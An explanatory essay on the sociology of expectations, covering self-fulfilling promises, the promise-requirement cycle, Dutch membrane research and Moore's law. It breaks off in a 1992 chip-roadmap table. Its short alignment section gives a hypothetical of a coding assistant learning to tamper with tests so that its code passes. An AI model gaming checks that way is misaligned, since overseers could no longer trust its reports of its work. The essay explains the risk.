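# The Sociology of Expectations and the Promise That AI Will Solve Its Own Alignment

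## How promises about technology act on the present

The sociology of expectations is a branch of science and technology studies, the social-scientific study of how research and engineering get done. It examines what people say and believe about technologies that do not work yet, and the effects of those statements and beliefs. An expectation is a statement or shared belief about what a technology will be able to do. It becomes a promise when someone voices it to win support, and other people can later hold the speaker to it. For example, a laboratory director who privately thinks that a drug will work has an expectation, which becomes a promise when she puts it in a grant application.

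Sociologists of expectations study what people do because of a forecast before its outcome is known, rather than whether it comes true. Hudson notes in *Future expectations* that popular visions of the future in the 1950s included holidays on the moon, jetpacks and electricity too cheap to meter. All of these turned out wrong, but a sociologist of expectations would ask who received money because others believed them, which lines of research laboratories dropped, and what rules governments wrote with them in mind. People can reorganise a whole industry around a forecast that turns out badly wrong, and being correct doesn't guarantee that a forecast made any difference. Nik Brown, Brian Rappert and Andrew Webster describe this change of question in the title of their introduction to the volume *Contested Futures* (2000) as a move "from looking into the future to looking at the future".

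The accuracy of a promise still matters to anyone with money or safety at stake. But whether a promise is true and whether it has social effects are separate questions that need different evidence. A record of grants and company plans can show that people moved money because of a promise, but not that the technology will work.

### Where the idea came from

The oldest source for the idea that promises act on the present is *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948). Merton imagined a sound bank in 1932 whose depositors come to believe a rumour that it cannot pay them. They queue to withdraw their savings, the queue alarms other depositors, and within two days the bank is insolvent. He pointed out that public predictions about banks or wars become part of the situation they describe, whereas predicting the return of Halley's comet has no effect on its orbit. Such prophecies are hard to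 detect, he argued, because whoever spread the rumour can point to the closed bank as proof of having been right. In a footnote he named the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy", which fails because people respond to it, but he did not develop the idea.

From here on, "self-fulfilling" describes a promise that becomes more likely to come true because people believe it, and "self-defeating" describes one that becomes less likely to for the same reason. Merton's usage is stricter because he required the original belief to be false, which nobody can establish at the outset for most promised technologies. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, avoids this problem by including beliefs that are "false or arbitrary", where arbitrary means that a different belief would have created a different reality. But he also requires that at least some of the people involved misunderstand the process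 and think their belief simply reflects the facts. He therefore excludes drivers in Britain, who know that they keep left because everyone else does. Promoters of new technologies often resemble these drivers more than they resemble Merton's depositors. Many know that engineers will build the technology only if enough people expect it, which gives them a reason to promise it.

The word "performative" came from philosophy. *Counterperformativity*, an essay by MacKenzie and Bamford, opens with a 1956 BBC radio talk in which the Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin observed that a groom who says "I do" is getting married, not reporting on a marriage. Sociologists later extended the term to statements, models and theories that change what they describe, and that is its meaning here.

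Some philosophers objected to this broader use of "performativity". In *Saving Austin from MacKenzie*, Mäki argued that saying "I bet" in the right circumstances is itself betting, whereas economists who publish a theory can at most cause traders to behave differently. Ortmann, in *But what is 'Performativity of Science'?*, replies that Austin also counted the effects speakers bring about by speaking, such as alarming someone, among the things people do with words. A technological promise commits the speaker by convention, and it may also cause listeners to move money or staff. The sociology of expectations mostly studies these effects on listeners. Mäki's objection therefore does little to undermine the field, but it does make clear that the field's claims are causal and need causal evidence.

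The study of technological promises in their own right began in the Netherlands. In his doctoral thesis, *Promising technology*, Van Lente (1993) argued that in every phase of innovation, statements of expectation protect some activities and even require others. He traced this process in a research project at the chemical company Akzo, the rise of membrane technology and the international race for high-definition television. He thought promises were becoming more influential because firms and ministries had taken a "strategic turn".

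*Contested Futures* followed in 2000, and two years later a group of scholars set up the Expectations Network, which described expectations as "fundamentally decisive" for the fortunes of new and old technologies. This claim was more a research agenda than a finding. *A Sociology of Expectations* (Brown and Michael, 2003) gave a narrower and better reason for studying expectations, which is that nobody can demonstrate a product's usefulness before it reaches the market, yet investment has to continue. Borup, Brown and colleagues (2006) then presented the field in *The sociology of expectations in science and technology*, an editorial for the journal *Technology Analysis and Strategic Management*.

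The newest work concentrates on hype, the loud and public end of the same subject. Pollock and Williams (2026), in *After Hype*, describe it as a structured practice and a business in its own right, and they propose "Hype Studies" as the name for research on it. Galanos, Belsunces Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mapping and Defining Critical Hype Studies*, had launched a parallel programme a few months earlier, with a more suspicious eye. In their view hype often narrows the range of futures that people consider possible and fundable. (The "hype cycle", the supposed path of a technology from rising excitement through disappointment to steady use, is a separate and more specific claim.)

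Healy (2006), in *MacKenzie's Engine*, recalls an older rule from the sociology of science, David Bloor's principle that sociologists should explain why people accept true theories in the same way as why they accept false ones. Applied to technology, this principle of symmetry means that kept promises need as much explaining as broken ones. A researcher who studies only failures will find excitement before every one of them, but will never learn whether excitement comes before successes too.

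### What a promise supplies

Scholars in the field usually say that an accepted promise supplies legitimacy, direction and coordination. To tell the three apart, suppose a small company announces that its new kind of battery will double the range of electric cars within ten years.

A promise can give work legitimacy. Before the announcement, an engineer at a large car maker who wanted to work on that odd battery chemistry had to justify herself, but if the promise catches on, her manager may have to justify not working on it. A promise also gives engineers direction. They could try to improve a hundred things about a battery, and a promise about range leads them to focus on the energy stored per kilogram and give less priority to, say, charging speed. Finally, a promise can coordinate people who may never meet. A mining firm, a car maker and a ministry can all plan for the same future without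 signing anything, because each expects the others to take part. A shared label helps them do so, such as an umbrella term that gathers scattered work into one field that people can promote and fund.

The company gets support early and has to account for it later, and the more widely people have repeated its promise, the more of them will feel entitled to an explanation. How far a disappointment spreads depends on what people believed. Expectations about a single product change quickly, those about a whole field last longer, and broad pictures of a desirable future, which scholars call sociotechnical imaginaries, last longest. For example, drivers and ministers could give up on this company's battery and still believe in electric cars.

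Technologies also do not attract promises in proportion to their importance. In the 1980s newspapers and policy papers were full of industrial robots, which made better pictures than programmable logic controllers, the plain boxes that run machinery on a factory floor. The controllers drew little notice and arguably changed more. Some useful technologies spread even though people promise little about them, so promises cannot explain all innovation.

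### The promise-requirement cycle

Van Lente's central claim was that promises turn into requirements. His account, the promise-requirement cycle, is the closest thing the field has to a mechanism, and the battery can illustrate each stage.

The cycle begins with the promise to double the range in ten years, which is still general and rather vague. It attracts interest, so the car maker sends people to look at the laboratory and the ministry asks for a briefing. If enough of them are persuaded, they give the company a protected space, meaning money, time and tolerance before the technology has to prove itself. The ministry awards a five-year grant. Nobody expects the team to sell a battery in those years, and nobody compares its crude first cells with the refined ones already on the market, because the new design would lose.

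The supporters, however, attach conditions to their protection. The car maker needs a cell that survives 1,000 charges, the ministry wants a price that ordinary drivers can pay, and safety inspectors want to know what happens in a crash. None of these requirements was in the company's original announcement, which promised range. To check on progress, the partners agree on milestones, including a cell that lasts 300 charges by the end of the second year.

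At the end of the second year, the best cell has lasted 250 charges. Strictly speaking, that misses the target, and the partners could stop. They could also decide that 250 is encouraging for such a new design. The company then revises its promise to cover delivery vans first, which need less range, and private cars some years later. A van maker becomes interested and adds its own requirements, and the cycle starts again. If the cell had lasted 400 charges, the promise would also have changed, probably to a bolder one with more funding.

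None of this requires anyone to lie. If a company learns from its tests, revising its promise is more honest than repeating it unchanged. But outsiders can hardly tell whether a company has learned something or is retreating, because either way they see a new promise with a later date. It helps to know whether the partners fixed the milestones in advance and whether they said what result would make them withdraw. If they did neither, they can renew the promise after almost any result.

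Each turn of the cycle also has lasting effects. By the fourth year, the car maker has redesigned the floor of its cars around the new cell, the ministry has trained inspectors for it, and researchers on a rival design have moved to other jobs. These changes can lead to lock-in, where past commitments make a course hard to abandon even when its promise weakens.

Backers can become locked in to a technology without being foolish or proud. Suppose the new battery and its rival would each cost 60 million to develop and be worth 100 million once finished. The backers have spent 40 million on the new battery, so finishing it takes another 20 million. Disappointing tests then reduce its expected worth to 70 million. Carrying on would gain them 50 million from that point (70 less 20), while starting afresh on the rival would gain them only 40 million (100 less 60). It is therefore sensible for them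 to carry on, even though they would choose the rival if they were starting now, because the new battery would then gain them only 10 million (70 less 60).

Lock-in is a matter of degree. In the same example, if the battery's expected value had fallen to 55 million, finishing it would have brought in a net 35 million, and the backers would have switched. Leaving a project costs less when commitments can carry over to another one, as general training and standard equipment can, and more when they fit only a single design.

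### Beliefs that change their own accuracy

The cycle explains how people act on a promise, but not whether their actions make it truer. Donald MacKenzie, a sociologist at the University of Edinburgh, has examined that question most carefully, in his study of a formula from finance.

An option is a contract that gives its holder the right to buy or sell an asset, typically a share, at a price fixed in advance. In the early 1970s Fischer Black, Myron Scholes and Robert C. Merton, the sociologist's son, worked out a formula for what an option ought to cost. Black sold printed sheets of the calculated prices, and traders carried them onto the exchange floor. As Healy retells the case, traders used the formula to find pairs of options on the same share whose prices were out of line with each other, and traded on the difference. Their trades pushed prices towards the values in the formula. When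 the economist Mark Rubinstein later tested the formula against market prices, he was looking for discrepancies that traders had been making money by removing, so the traders seem to have helped the formula pass his test.

MacKenzie (2006) writes in *Is Economics Performative?* that to call economics performative is to argue that "it does things", rather than only describing the economy. He distinguishes several grades of performativity. People may merely use a theory, or their use of it may make some practical difference. In the most interesting case, using the theory makes economic life more like the theory's picture of it. MacKenzie calls this "Barnesian" performativity, after the sociologist Barry Barnes. Counterperformativity is his term for the opposite case, in which using a theory makes the world less like the theory's picture.

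MacKenzie and Bamford reserve the term "counterperformativity" for cases where people's use of a model undermines its assumptions, not cases where the model merely fits badly. For example, a risk model might assume that an investor can always sell without moving the price. One fund can follow the model without harm, but if every fund follows it and they all get the signal to sell on the same morning, their combined selling makes the price collapse and the assumption fail.

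Healy points to a limit on what belief can do, one that MacKenzie himself conceded. If Black and Scholes had made an algebra mistake and published prices half or double the correct ones, traders who used the formula would have lost money steadily, and its use could not have lasted. Healy concludes that the formula did well partly because it was a real discovery about how to price options, and that traders' use of it closed a gap between the formula and market prices that was possible to close. The same must hold for technologies, and probably more strictly, since markets consist of people's behaviour and batteries do not. Funders who believe in a battery can pay for better engineers and more attempts, but they cannot change its chemistry.

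### The belief-outcome curve

A simple graph, the belief-outcome curve, makes these differences easier to handle. It is a teaching device made for this reference, not a term from the literature, and all its figures are invented. Let *q* be what people believe the chance of success to be, and let *f*(*q*) be the chance of success that results when they act on that belief.

| Kind of promise | *f*(0.2) | *f*(0.5) | *f*(0.8) |
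|---|---|---|---|
| Self-fulfilling | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Self-defeating | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Inert | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

A promise about a technology can be self-fulfilling. Suppose that when people give the technology an 80 per cent chance of success, investors fund it and good engineers join, which raises its real chance to 90 per cent. When people give it 20 per cent, the same design gets few resources and its chance falls to 10 per cent. Suppose also that people repeatedly adjust their belief to match the new chance, and that on a graph of real chance against belief, straight lines connect these two points to each other and to 0 and 100 per cent at the ends. A group that starts at 60 per cent then moves to 63, 68, 74 and 82 per cent, on its way to certainty, while a group that starts at 40 per cent falls to 37, 32, 26 and 18 per cent. Between the two ends, only a belief of exactly 50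 per cent stays where it is, and the smallest piece of news will send it towards one extreme or the other. A confident optimist and a confident pessimist could therefore each have been proved right, and either could cite the outcome as evidence, as Merton's prophet does when he points to the closed bank.

A self-defeating promise becomes less likely to come true when people believe it strongly. If people think success is 80 per cent certain, they relax. The funder cancels the backup project, the testers skip a few checks, and the chance of success falls to 40 per cent, so the forecast of 80 per cent is wrong partly because people believed it. If they think the chance is only 20 per cent, they worry and work harder, and it rises to 60 per cent. If people keep revising their belief to match the resulting chance, a group that starts at 80 per cent goes to 40, then 53, then 49, and settles at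 50.

The inert promise has a 30 per cent chance of coming true whatever anyone believes. Investors who thought the chance was 80 per cent will still have put in far too much money, and other projects may have gone without. A promise can therefore have large effects on money, careers and rules without changing its own chance of coming true, so a funding boom is not evidence that the chance rises with belief.

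A real curve may change shape along its length. A technology that nobody funds is unlikely to succeed, so the curve probably rises at the low end, but past some point another hundred million may add nothing. Ortmann's concept of "referent malleability" is close to the slope of the curve. It is the degree to which making a statement changes the thing it refers to, in a way that affects whether the statement is true. Astronomers' claims about a comet have no referent malleability, while claims about banks have a good deal. Claims about technologies fall somewhere in between, and researchers have to determine where case by case.

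### Is the theory trivially true?

A sceptic may well think it obvious that promises matter, since people act on what they believe about the future. Healy raises this worry about MacKenzie's work on finance. Markets consist of what people do, so any idea that people act on will change a market somehow, and the bar for calling it performative "might be too low". Some of the concept's supporters share the concern. In the review *The modes of performativity* (2025), Unal, Polillo and two colleagues, one of them MacKenzie, counted 6,741 publications that use the term. *How Performativity Works Across Disciplines* (2026), a post about the same project, concedes that a precise concept may become a vague slogan if everything seems performative.

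A harsher critique, which Foss (2006) posted in *Pomo Periscope VI*, argues that no event could count against performativity theorists. They call a theory performative if the world comes to match it and counterperformative if it does not.

Both complaints are fair against loose uses of the idea. A tighter use would rely on the belief-outcome curve, *f*(*q*). The theory bears on whether promises come true only where the curve is not flat, so anyone applying it to that question has to claim that the curve slopes over some range of belief, and in which direction, preferably before the outcome is known. Such a claim can be false, and *economic* performativity has failed tests of this sort. According to *Questioning the performativity thesis* (2009), the auctions run by the FCC, the American communications regulator, did not make auction theory true in any meaningful way, although enthusiasts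 had treated them as a prime example.

It is hard to show that the curve slopes, meaning that belief affects a technology's chance of success, because we can observe only one point on it. Suppose people gave a technology a 0.8 chance and it succeeded. The self-fulfilling curve puts its real chance at 0.9, but so does a flat curve on which the technology was good enough to have a 0.9 chance whatever people believed. The two curves differ at a belief of 0.2, where the self-fulfilling curve gives a chance of 0.1 and the flat curve still gives 0.9, but nobody observed that case. Showing that the promise mattered therefore requires evidence about what would have happened without it.

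Biggs makes the same demand of self-fulfilling prophecies in general and describes ways to meet it. He argues that researchers should manipulate belief where they can. In a 1968 experiment, Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson picked pupils at random, told their teachers that these children had unusual potential, and compared them with their classmates at the end of the year. Medical researchers have given patients a painkiller through a drip without telling them, and compared their pain with that of patients who knew they were receiving it. Biggs regards such results as a lower bound on the effect of belief, because a belief planted by an experimenter is usually weaker than one people arrive at in earnest. His example is an operation for chest pain that surgeons first reported as a great success. Comparison with sham surgery later showed that the operation had no physical effect, and the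 sham surgery relieved less pain than the enthusiastic surgeons' operations had.

Researchers can sometimes study a real case of a belief that they know, in retrospect, was baseless. Charles Ponzi promised investors in Boston a 50 per cent return in 45 days from trading in postal coupons, but never tried to carry out the trade. He paid early investors with later investors' money, which drew in more investors until the scheme collapsed. The case is relevant to the finance of new technologies because it shows that a belief in high returns can produce them for a while without a working product.

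Researchers cannot randomly assign governments to believe in a technology such as a new battery, so they rely on weaker evidence. They can compare similar technologies of which only one attracted a great promise, compare countries that took up a promise with countries that did not, or trace the order in which promise, money and results arrived. Biggs describes another method, from the study of bank failures. Economic historians first estimate how many failures can be explained by banks' finances and outside shocks, then consider panic as a possible cause of the rest. This method is useful but limited, because the unexplained failures also include any caused by factors the researchers did not measure.

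### Alignment and automated alignment research

Alignment is the work of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. Developers train modern systems on large amounts of data and reward the behaviour they want, rather than programming that behaviour line by line, so a system may learn a goal that resembles the intended one but departs from it in new situations. If developers reward a programming assistant whenever its code passes the tests, it may learn to write good code or to tamper with the tests. Alignment researchers try to prevent such failures through training and to detect them when they occur, including in systems whose work is too long or too difficult for people to check in full. In automated alignment research, AI systems largely carry out this research themselves. They suggest ideas, write code, run experiments and interpret the results, while people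 set the aims and check at least some of the work. The promise is that AI systems will do the research needed to align later ones.

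## Membrane technology in the Netherlands: how a label became a research field

In engineering, a membrane is a thin barrier that lets some substances through and holds others back. In reverse osmosis, pumps press salt water against a dense film, and the water passes through while most of the salt stays behind. In dialysis for failed kidneys, waste molecules move across a membrane from the patient's blood into a cleaner liquid. Filtration membranes work more like very fine sieves. These processes had different customers and specialists, and until the late 1970s engineers had little reason to group them together.

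In *The Rise of Membrane Technology* (1998), Harro van Lente and Arie Rip, a Dutch scholar of science policy, examined how membrane technology became a research field in the Netherlands. They found work on reverse osmosis, dialysis and filtration before the late 1970s, but nothing called "membrane technology". A decade later Dutch researchers had a national programme under that name. Van Lente had already used membranes in his thesis as a case of the promise-requirement cycle. The 1998 article starts earlier, with how people came to talk about the field before it existed, and then shows how money and organisations helped create it.

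### Title words in four magazines

Van Lente and Rip counted the words in the titles of relevant articles in four engineering magazines.

| Word in title | 1978–83 (87 titles) | 1984–89 (115 titles) |
|---|---|---|
| "technology" | 9 (10%) | 26 (23%) |
| "filtration" | 31 (36%) | 14 (12%) |

The drop in the use of "filtration" is far too steep to be due to chance. The rise of "technology" is less certain, since chance alone would produce a gap that large a few times in a hundred, and more than three quarters of the later titles still didn't use the word. "Technology" may also have become more popular in engineering titles generally during the 1980s. Counting the word in the titles of articles about pumps or heat exchangers would help to test this.

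The articles also changed. Those from 1978 start from a problem and consider membranes as one possible solution, while those from 1986 start from membrane technology and then discuss what it could do. For example, an author who asks how a dairy should concentrate its whey has to compare membranes with evaporators, and may choose evaporators. An author who starts from membrane technology can treat whey as one application among many, and turn to another if membranes work badly for whey.

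The older way of thinking about membranes had its own grand promise. An interview by Olav Lammers from around 2015 presents the membrane researcher Erik Roesink as a pioneer of a technique whose early inspiration came partly from President Kennedy. In the early 1960s, Kennedy supposedly remarked that anyone who could turn salt water into fresh would deserve two Nobel prizes, one for technology and one for peace. The remark applied to any method of producing fresh water, with or without membranes.

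### The mission to Japan

Membrane research at the University of Twente began in the early 1970s under Professor Kees Smolders, the central figure in van Lente and Rip's account. The turning point in their account is a 1982 Dutch mission to Japan, which set out to study "membrane filtration technology" and came back recommending a research programme on "membrane technology".

Dropping the word "filtration" made for a larger coalition. A membrane programme had an obvious place for chemists working on dialysis or gas separation, who would have had to explain why they belonged in a filtration programme. It also had a place for the companies that might one day buy their results. But the broader name made the promise vaguer, because nobody had to say which of the processes would succeed.

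Van Lente and Rip use the term "promise champion" for someone who, like Smolders, takes up a promise and carries it from one audience to another. A champion doesn't have to invent a better membrane, but he does have to convince officials that industry is interested and convince industry that the government is serious. He usually has something to gain as well. Smolders ran a laboratory that a national programme could be expected to support. That doesn't make him insincere, but his enthusiasm shouldn't be treated as independent evidence about membranes.

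The trip also illustrates what they call mutual positioning. When people describe a technological future, they give themselves and others a place in it. A report that Japanese companies are busy with membranes casts the Netherlands as a country that may fall behind and the government as able to prevent it. This positioning needs the label, because a country that is ahead in dialysis and behind in reverse osmosis can lag in "membrane technology" only once people treat such applications as a single race.

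The next step is agenda building, in which participants turn the shared promise into a list of work. Once a programme exists, someone has to decide what it will fund, and problems common to several processes move up the list. Clogging is one such problem. A waterworks manager would see it as a nuisance with one piece of equipment, but someone with a membrane programme to fill would see it as a research theme. Roesink was still working on it decades later, and he explained to Lammers that reverse osmosis membranes clog fairly quickly and that the bleach used to clean them soon destroys them.

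### Why a government would pay for a label

The Dutch state provided the money through one of its innovation-oriented research programmes, known by the Dutch initials IOP. These programmes paid for research, much of it at universities, on subjects that industry was expected to need. The work of Smolders and his allies therefore had to be scientific enough for a university and useful enough for an economic policy.

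Governments had recently started to support work of this kind. Rip and Voß (2013), in *Umbrella Terms as Mediators in the Governance of emerging Science and Technology*, describe a change in science policy that began in the 1970s, when funding agencies started to draw up "strategic" research programmes. They use the 1984 definition by the policy researchers John Irvine and Ben Martin, in which strategic research is basic research carried out in the expectation that it will produce a broad base of knowledge likely to help solve recognised practical problems, current or future. This makes an expectation part of the funding category, so applicants have to make a future use believable but don't have to show a product, or even a problem that exists yet.

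A good umbrella term makes that much easier. Rip and Voß describe such a term as starting out as a fragile proposal, in effect a sales pitch for a bundle of research. Scientists supply the research, and officials with budgets to justify look for fields they can connect to a public interest. If both groups adopt the term, it can become the name of a programme, then of a centre or a course, and by then it is awkward to do without. Rip and Voß list membrane science and technology since the 1970s as an early and "less grandiose" example.

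Scientists had given their work attractive names long before this. In the 1910s and 1920s, promoters of colloid science presented colloids as a fourth phase of matter and the key to understanding life, but their audience was mostly other scientists. When civil servants and companies join the audience, researchers must also promise usefulness through the name, and the newcomers can later hold them to that promise. Rip and Voß stress that an umbrella term first protects researchers from demands for results and later becomes a way to make those demands. Researchers who relabel old work to get funding may have to change the work after all.

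### Eighty-two visitors and six posters

In 1989 the membrane programme held a day at which participants could present their work on posters. Firms sent 82 people, who brought 6 posters, while universities sent 72 people, who brought 26.

Van Lente and Rip conclude that many firms came because other firms were coming. An example with invented figures shows why this was reasonable. Suppose sending someone costs a company 1,000 guilders, and the company will lose 50,000 if membranes turn out to matter and it stayed away while its competitors attended. It should send someone if it thinks the chance of that loss is more than 2 per cent. The hall could therefore be full even if hardly anyone in it had much faith in membranes. Yet a ministry official would see 82 people from industry as proof of demand, and the visitors themselves would see the crowd as a reason to come back next year.

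The poster counts alone aren't enough to support this interpretation. Firms have good reasons not to show their best results in public, so the six posters may reflect secrecy more than idle curiosity. But the day does show that companies were willing to treat "membrane technology" as something worth following, which none of them could have done ten years earlier.

Some did more than watch. X-Flow, a membrane maker, grew directly out of the Twente circle. According to *History*, an account by its present owner, Pentair, Dick Koenhen founded the company in 1984 (van Lente and Rip give 1986), and Lute Broens of the University of Twente joined him later. They worked with the university to develop their product, a microfiltration membrane that attracted water instead of repelling it as the usual ones did. Roesink, a student of Smolders, became X-Flow's research manager and was among the people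 van Lente and Rip interviewed. The programme offered companies like this knowledge and trained staff.

Established companies expanded into membranes from their existing businesses. Leushuis, an engineering firm that built systems for handling liquids, bought a stake in X-Flow and worked with it on new applications. Norit, which made activated carbon for purifying water and food, bought Leushuis in 1997 and became X-Flow's sole owner later that year. In 2000 it also bought the membrane business of the engineering group Stork. Membranes complemented the activated carbon that Norit already sold to the same customers.

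By Pentair's account, though, X-Flow changed direction because of an outbreak in Milwaukee, Wisconsin. In 1993 the parasite *Cryptosporidium* got into the city's drinking water, made more than 400,000 people ill and killed about 100. Stricter rules followed, as did demand for better filters. By 2011, when Pentair bought it, X-Flow had 35 per cent of the world market for ultrafiltration, which uses finer pores than microfiltration. The programme and the Twente group helped to put people and know-how in place, but the much bigger market came from an accident that nobody in 1982 had promised to guard against.

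### Did the label do the work?

The most doubtful part of Van Lente and Rip's case is their claim that no technical breakthrough lay behind the rise of membrane technology. Early desalination membranes made of cellulose acetate resisted heat and chemicals poorly. Aromatic polyamide, which researchers proposed in 1971, was tougher but let far less water through. In the late 1970s, the American chemist John Cadotte and his colleagues found a way to form an extremely thin polyamide layer on a porous support. Freger and Ramon (2021) call this a major breakthrough and a key factor in the rapid growth of desalination. Lu and Elimelech (2021), in *Fabrication of desalination membranes by interfacial polymerization*, still describe such membranes as the state of the art.

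Cadotte's membranes arrived just as van Lente and Rip's magazine counts begin, so engineers may have started to talk about membrane technology because they finally had a membrane that worked well. I doubt this is the whole explanation, since a better membrane for reverse osmosis gives nobody a reason to file dialysis under the same heading, or to drop "filtration" from the name of a programme. But success in one process may well have made the others more credible, in which case the label was spreading a reputation that chemists had earned.

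The counts also don't establish the order of events, because the second period, 1984–89, begins after the mission to Japan and covers the years of the programme. Writers may have adopted the new term first and helped to attract the money, or they may have adopted it in response to the money. Van Lente and Rip describe their evidence from magazine titles, interviews and attendance figures as only partly integrated.

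They also studied a single country, with no comparison case. The member list of WA-MS, the world association of membrane societies, includes possible comparisons. Membrane researchers have organised themselves in North America, France, Russia, Mexico and elsewhere, so a Dutch programme can't have been necessary for the field to exist. Poland is the most interesting case because its society dates only from 2011, after more than 50 years of membrane research at several universities. Evidently people can study membranes for decades without much of an organisation around them. A comparison of the two countries could address whether the Dutch got more out of their research by organising early.

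Rip and Voß show that umbrella terms do not always catch on. Researchers who wanted a science of sustainability proposed several competing names, among them "global change research" and "earth system science", and none became dominant. Because some labels fail to hold a field together, the claim that a label can do so is not trivial. However, Rip is an author of both studies, and the later one uses membranes as an example without retesting the earlier account.

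The Dutch evidence bears on the belief-outcome curve for two outcomes, the formation of a research field and the success of the membranes. Belief in membrane technology very probably made the field more likely to form, since a field consists largely of people who agree to belong to it. There is much less evidence that Dutch belief improved the membranes' prospects.

### Membranes since

Membrane plants now make up more than 80 per cent of the world's desalination capacity, according to *Wired for water*, a 2026 commentary from the International Energy Agency (IEA). The EU Blue Economy Observatory gives a lower estimate of about 70 per cent for reverse osmosis in 2024. The main rival, thermal desalination, evaporates seawater and condenses the vapour, and its core process can use up to ten times as much energy. Nearly all the capacity added outside the Middle East and North Africa since 1970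 uses reverse osmosis, which the IEA attributes partly to higher fuel prices in those countries. Thermal plants long dominated in the Middle East and North Africa, but the last major new one there opened in Qatar in 2018.

Little of this success in desalination can be credited to the Dutch programme. When Lammers wrote his article, no company in the Netherlands made reverse osmosis membranes. The Dutch water company Oasen, which hoped to convert all seven of its treatment sites to reverse osmosis, was testing 15 membranes from international suppliers.

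The organisations have outlasted the original programme. According to WA-MS, Dutch researchers and companies founded a membrane society in 1991 to continue the programme's activities. The society kept up the poster day and published the 80-page *Membraantechnologie 9* (1998) to go with it. It was still co-hosting a meeting on membrane separations in September 2025, according to NLGUTS's *Membraanscheidingen (met NMG)*. The promises have continued too. Roesink expected a large market for hollow-fibre membranes within ten years. He also pointed to a trial on the Afsluitdijk, a dam in the north of the country, where researchers were using membranes to generate electricity by mixing fresh and salt water. The eventual aim was a 200-megawatt power station.

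## Moore's law: a forecast the chip industry used as a target

The evidence that belief helped a technology improve is stronger for computer chips than for Dutch membranes. Moore's law is Gordon Moore's forecast that the number of components on a chip would double every year, which he later revised to every two years. Chip makers kept close to the slower pace for decades. Moore came to believe they managed it partly because they expected to, and many people in the industry agree.

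### The forecasts of 1965 and 1975

A chip, or integrated circuit, is a piece of silicon on which a manufacturer makes many components together instead of wiring them together one by one. Most are now transistors, which act as switches. In 1965, when Moore directed research at Fairchild Semiconductor in California, hardly anyone except NASA and the American military bought chips.

Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, based his forecast on the cost per component. Adding components to a chip spreads the cost of its packaging over more of them, but also raises the risk that a defect will ruin the whole chip. The cost per component is therefore lowest at some intermediate number of components. Moore put this number at 50 in 1965, and expected it to reach about 1,000 in 1970 and 65,000 in 1975.

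Moore had a graph of five points, on which the number of components on a chip had roughly doubled every year. Fairchild was about to release a chip with some 64 components, and ten more doublings would bring that to 65,536 (64 × 2¹⁰). In *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law* (IEEE Spectrum, 2015), Chris Mack, a specialist in printing circuit patterns, compares this forecast with the outcome. In 1975 Intel, which Moore had co-founded, was preparing a memory chip with about 32,000 components. That was about half the forecast, which is one year behind at a rate of doubling every year.

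In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) then broke the growth down into its causes. Sixteen annual doublings since the single transistor of 1959 made a 65,000-fold increase. Larger chips accounted for a factor of 20 and finer lines for a factor of 32, or 640 together. The remaining factor of about 100 came from cleverer design, which used more of the chip's surface. Intel's new memory chip, a charge-coupled device, left hardly any surface unused, so Moore thought design could contribute at most another factor of four. Without the design gains, the 16 years of growth would have been 640-fold, a doubling about every 21 months. Moore forecast a doubling every two years by the end of the decade, which gives a 32-fold increase in ten years, compared with 1,024-fold from annual doubling.

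Part of Moore's reasoning failed almost immediately. Natural background radiation disturbed the new memory chips and Intel abandoned them, so growth slowed at once rather than gradually. In *Establishing Moore's Law* (2006), Ethan Mollick concludes that Moore predicted the new rate correctly but overestimated the number of components.

Mollick also argues that "Moore's law" is a series of different laws under one name. Moore's 1975 graph showed no chips from 1965 to 1968, because no product in those years came close to what factories could make. Robert Noyce, Intel's other founder, reprinted the graph in two popular articles in 1977 without explaining the gap, and readers saw what looked like unbroken growth. Later writers applied the law to processor speed as well as the number of components. Moore (1995), in *Lithography and the future of Moore's law*, remarked that the term had come to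 cover almost anything in the industry that makes a straight line on semi-log paper. Some of the law's reputation for accuracy therefore comes from people choosing the measure afterwards. The growth was real, though. Mollick plotted 43 memory chips from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s and found that transistors per square millimetre doubled about every 26 months.

### Why suppliers needed a date

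Making a chip takes many steps, and a change to one usually requires changes to others. If a company buys a machine that prints finer lines, it also needs light-sensitive chemicals that can record them and instruments that can detect smaller defects. Different firms make these products and have to start work years before the factory needs them. The historian Cyrus Mody explains in IEEE Spectrum's *What Kind of Thing Is Moore's Law?* that chip makers increasingly left long-range research to equipment suppliers, universities and governments. These organisations depended on one another but couldn't see each other's plans.

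Suppose, using invented figures, that a new generation of chips needs ten new products from ten suppliers, and that each supplier, guessing the date alone, has an 80 per cent chance of being ready in the right year. If their delays are independent, the chance that all ten are ready is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent. If a shared date raises each supplier's chance to 98 per cent, the chance that all ten are ready rises to about 82 per cent. A shared date also protects suppliers from being ready too early, since a printing machine finished two years before the chemicals it needs earns nothing until they arrive.

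Moore's law gave chip companies a timetable. Flamm (2004), in *Moore's Law and the Economics of Semiconductor Price Trends*, describes the law up to the 1980s as a self-reinforcing set of expectations. Companies kept to the timetable because they believed that their competitors would and that anyone who fell behind would lose sales, and probably not because it was the most profitable timetable in itself.

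Mollick's history of the 64K memory chip, which stored about 64,000 bits, shows how competition enforced the pace. American manufacturers used the chip to try out techniques they would need for the next generation, and ran into delays. Japanese companies upgraded their existing 16K designs and reached the market almost two years earlier. The first companies to sell a new memory chip could expand production and cut prices before the others arrived, and by 1983 Japanese firms had three quarters of the world market for this type of memory. Mollick argues that in earlier years the American delays would only have postponed the whole generation of chips.

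### From a shared rate to a roadmap

In the 1990s the industry started to write the timetable down. American chip makers had formed a research consortium, SEMATECH, in the late 1980s, and the Defense Department paid half its costs. Spencer and Seidel describe in *International Technology Roadmaps* how SEMATECH and its partners gathered about 200 people from companies, universities and government in Texas in November 1992, with Moore as chair. Eleven working groups set out what chip factories would need over the next 15 years. The table gives some of their targets.

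| Start of production | 1992 | 1995 | 1998 | 2001 | 2004 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest feature (thousandths of a millimetre) | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Bits on a memory chip (millions) | 16 | 64 | 256 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 16,000 |
| Size of that chip (mm²) | 132 | 200 | 320 | 500 | 700 | 1,000 |
| Processing cost per cm² of silicon | $4.00 | $3.90 | $3.80 | $3.70 | $3.60 | $3.50 |

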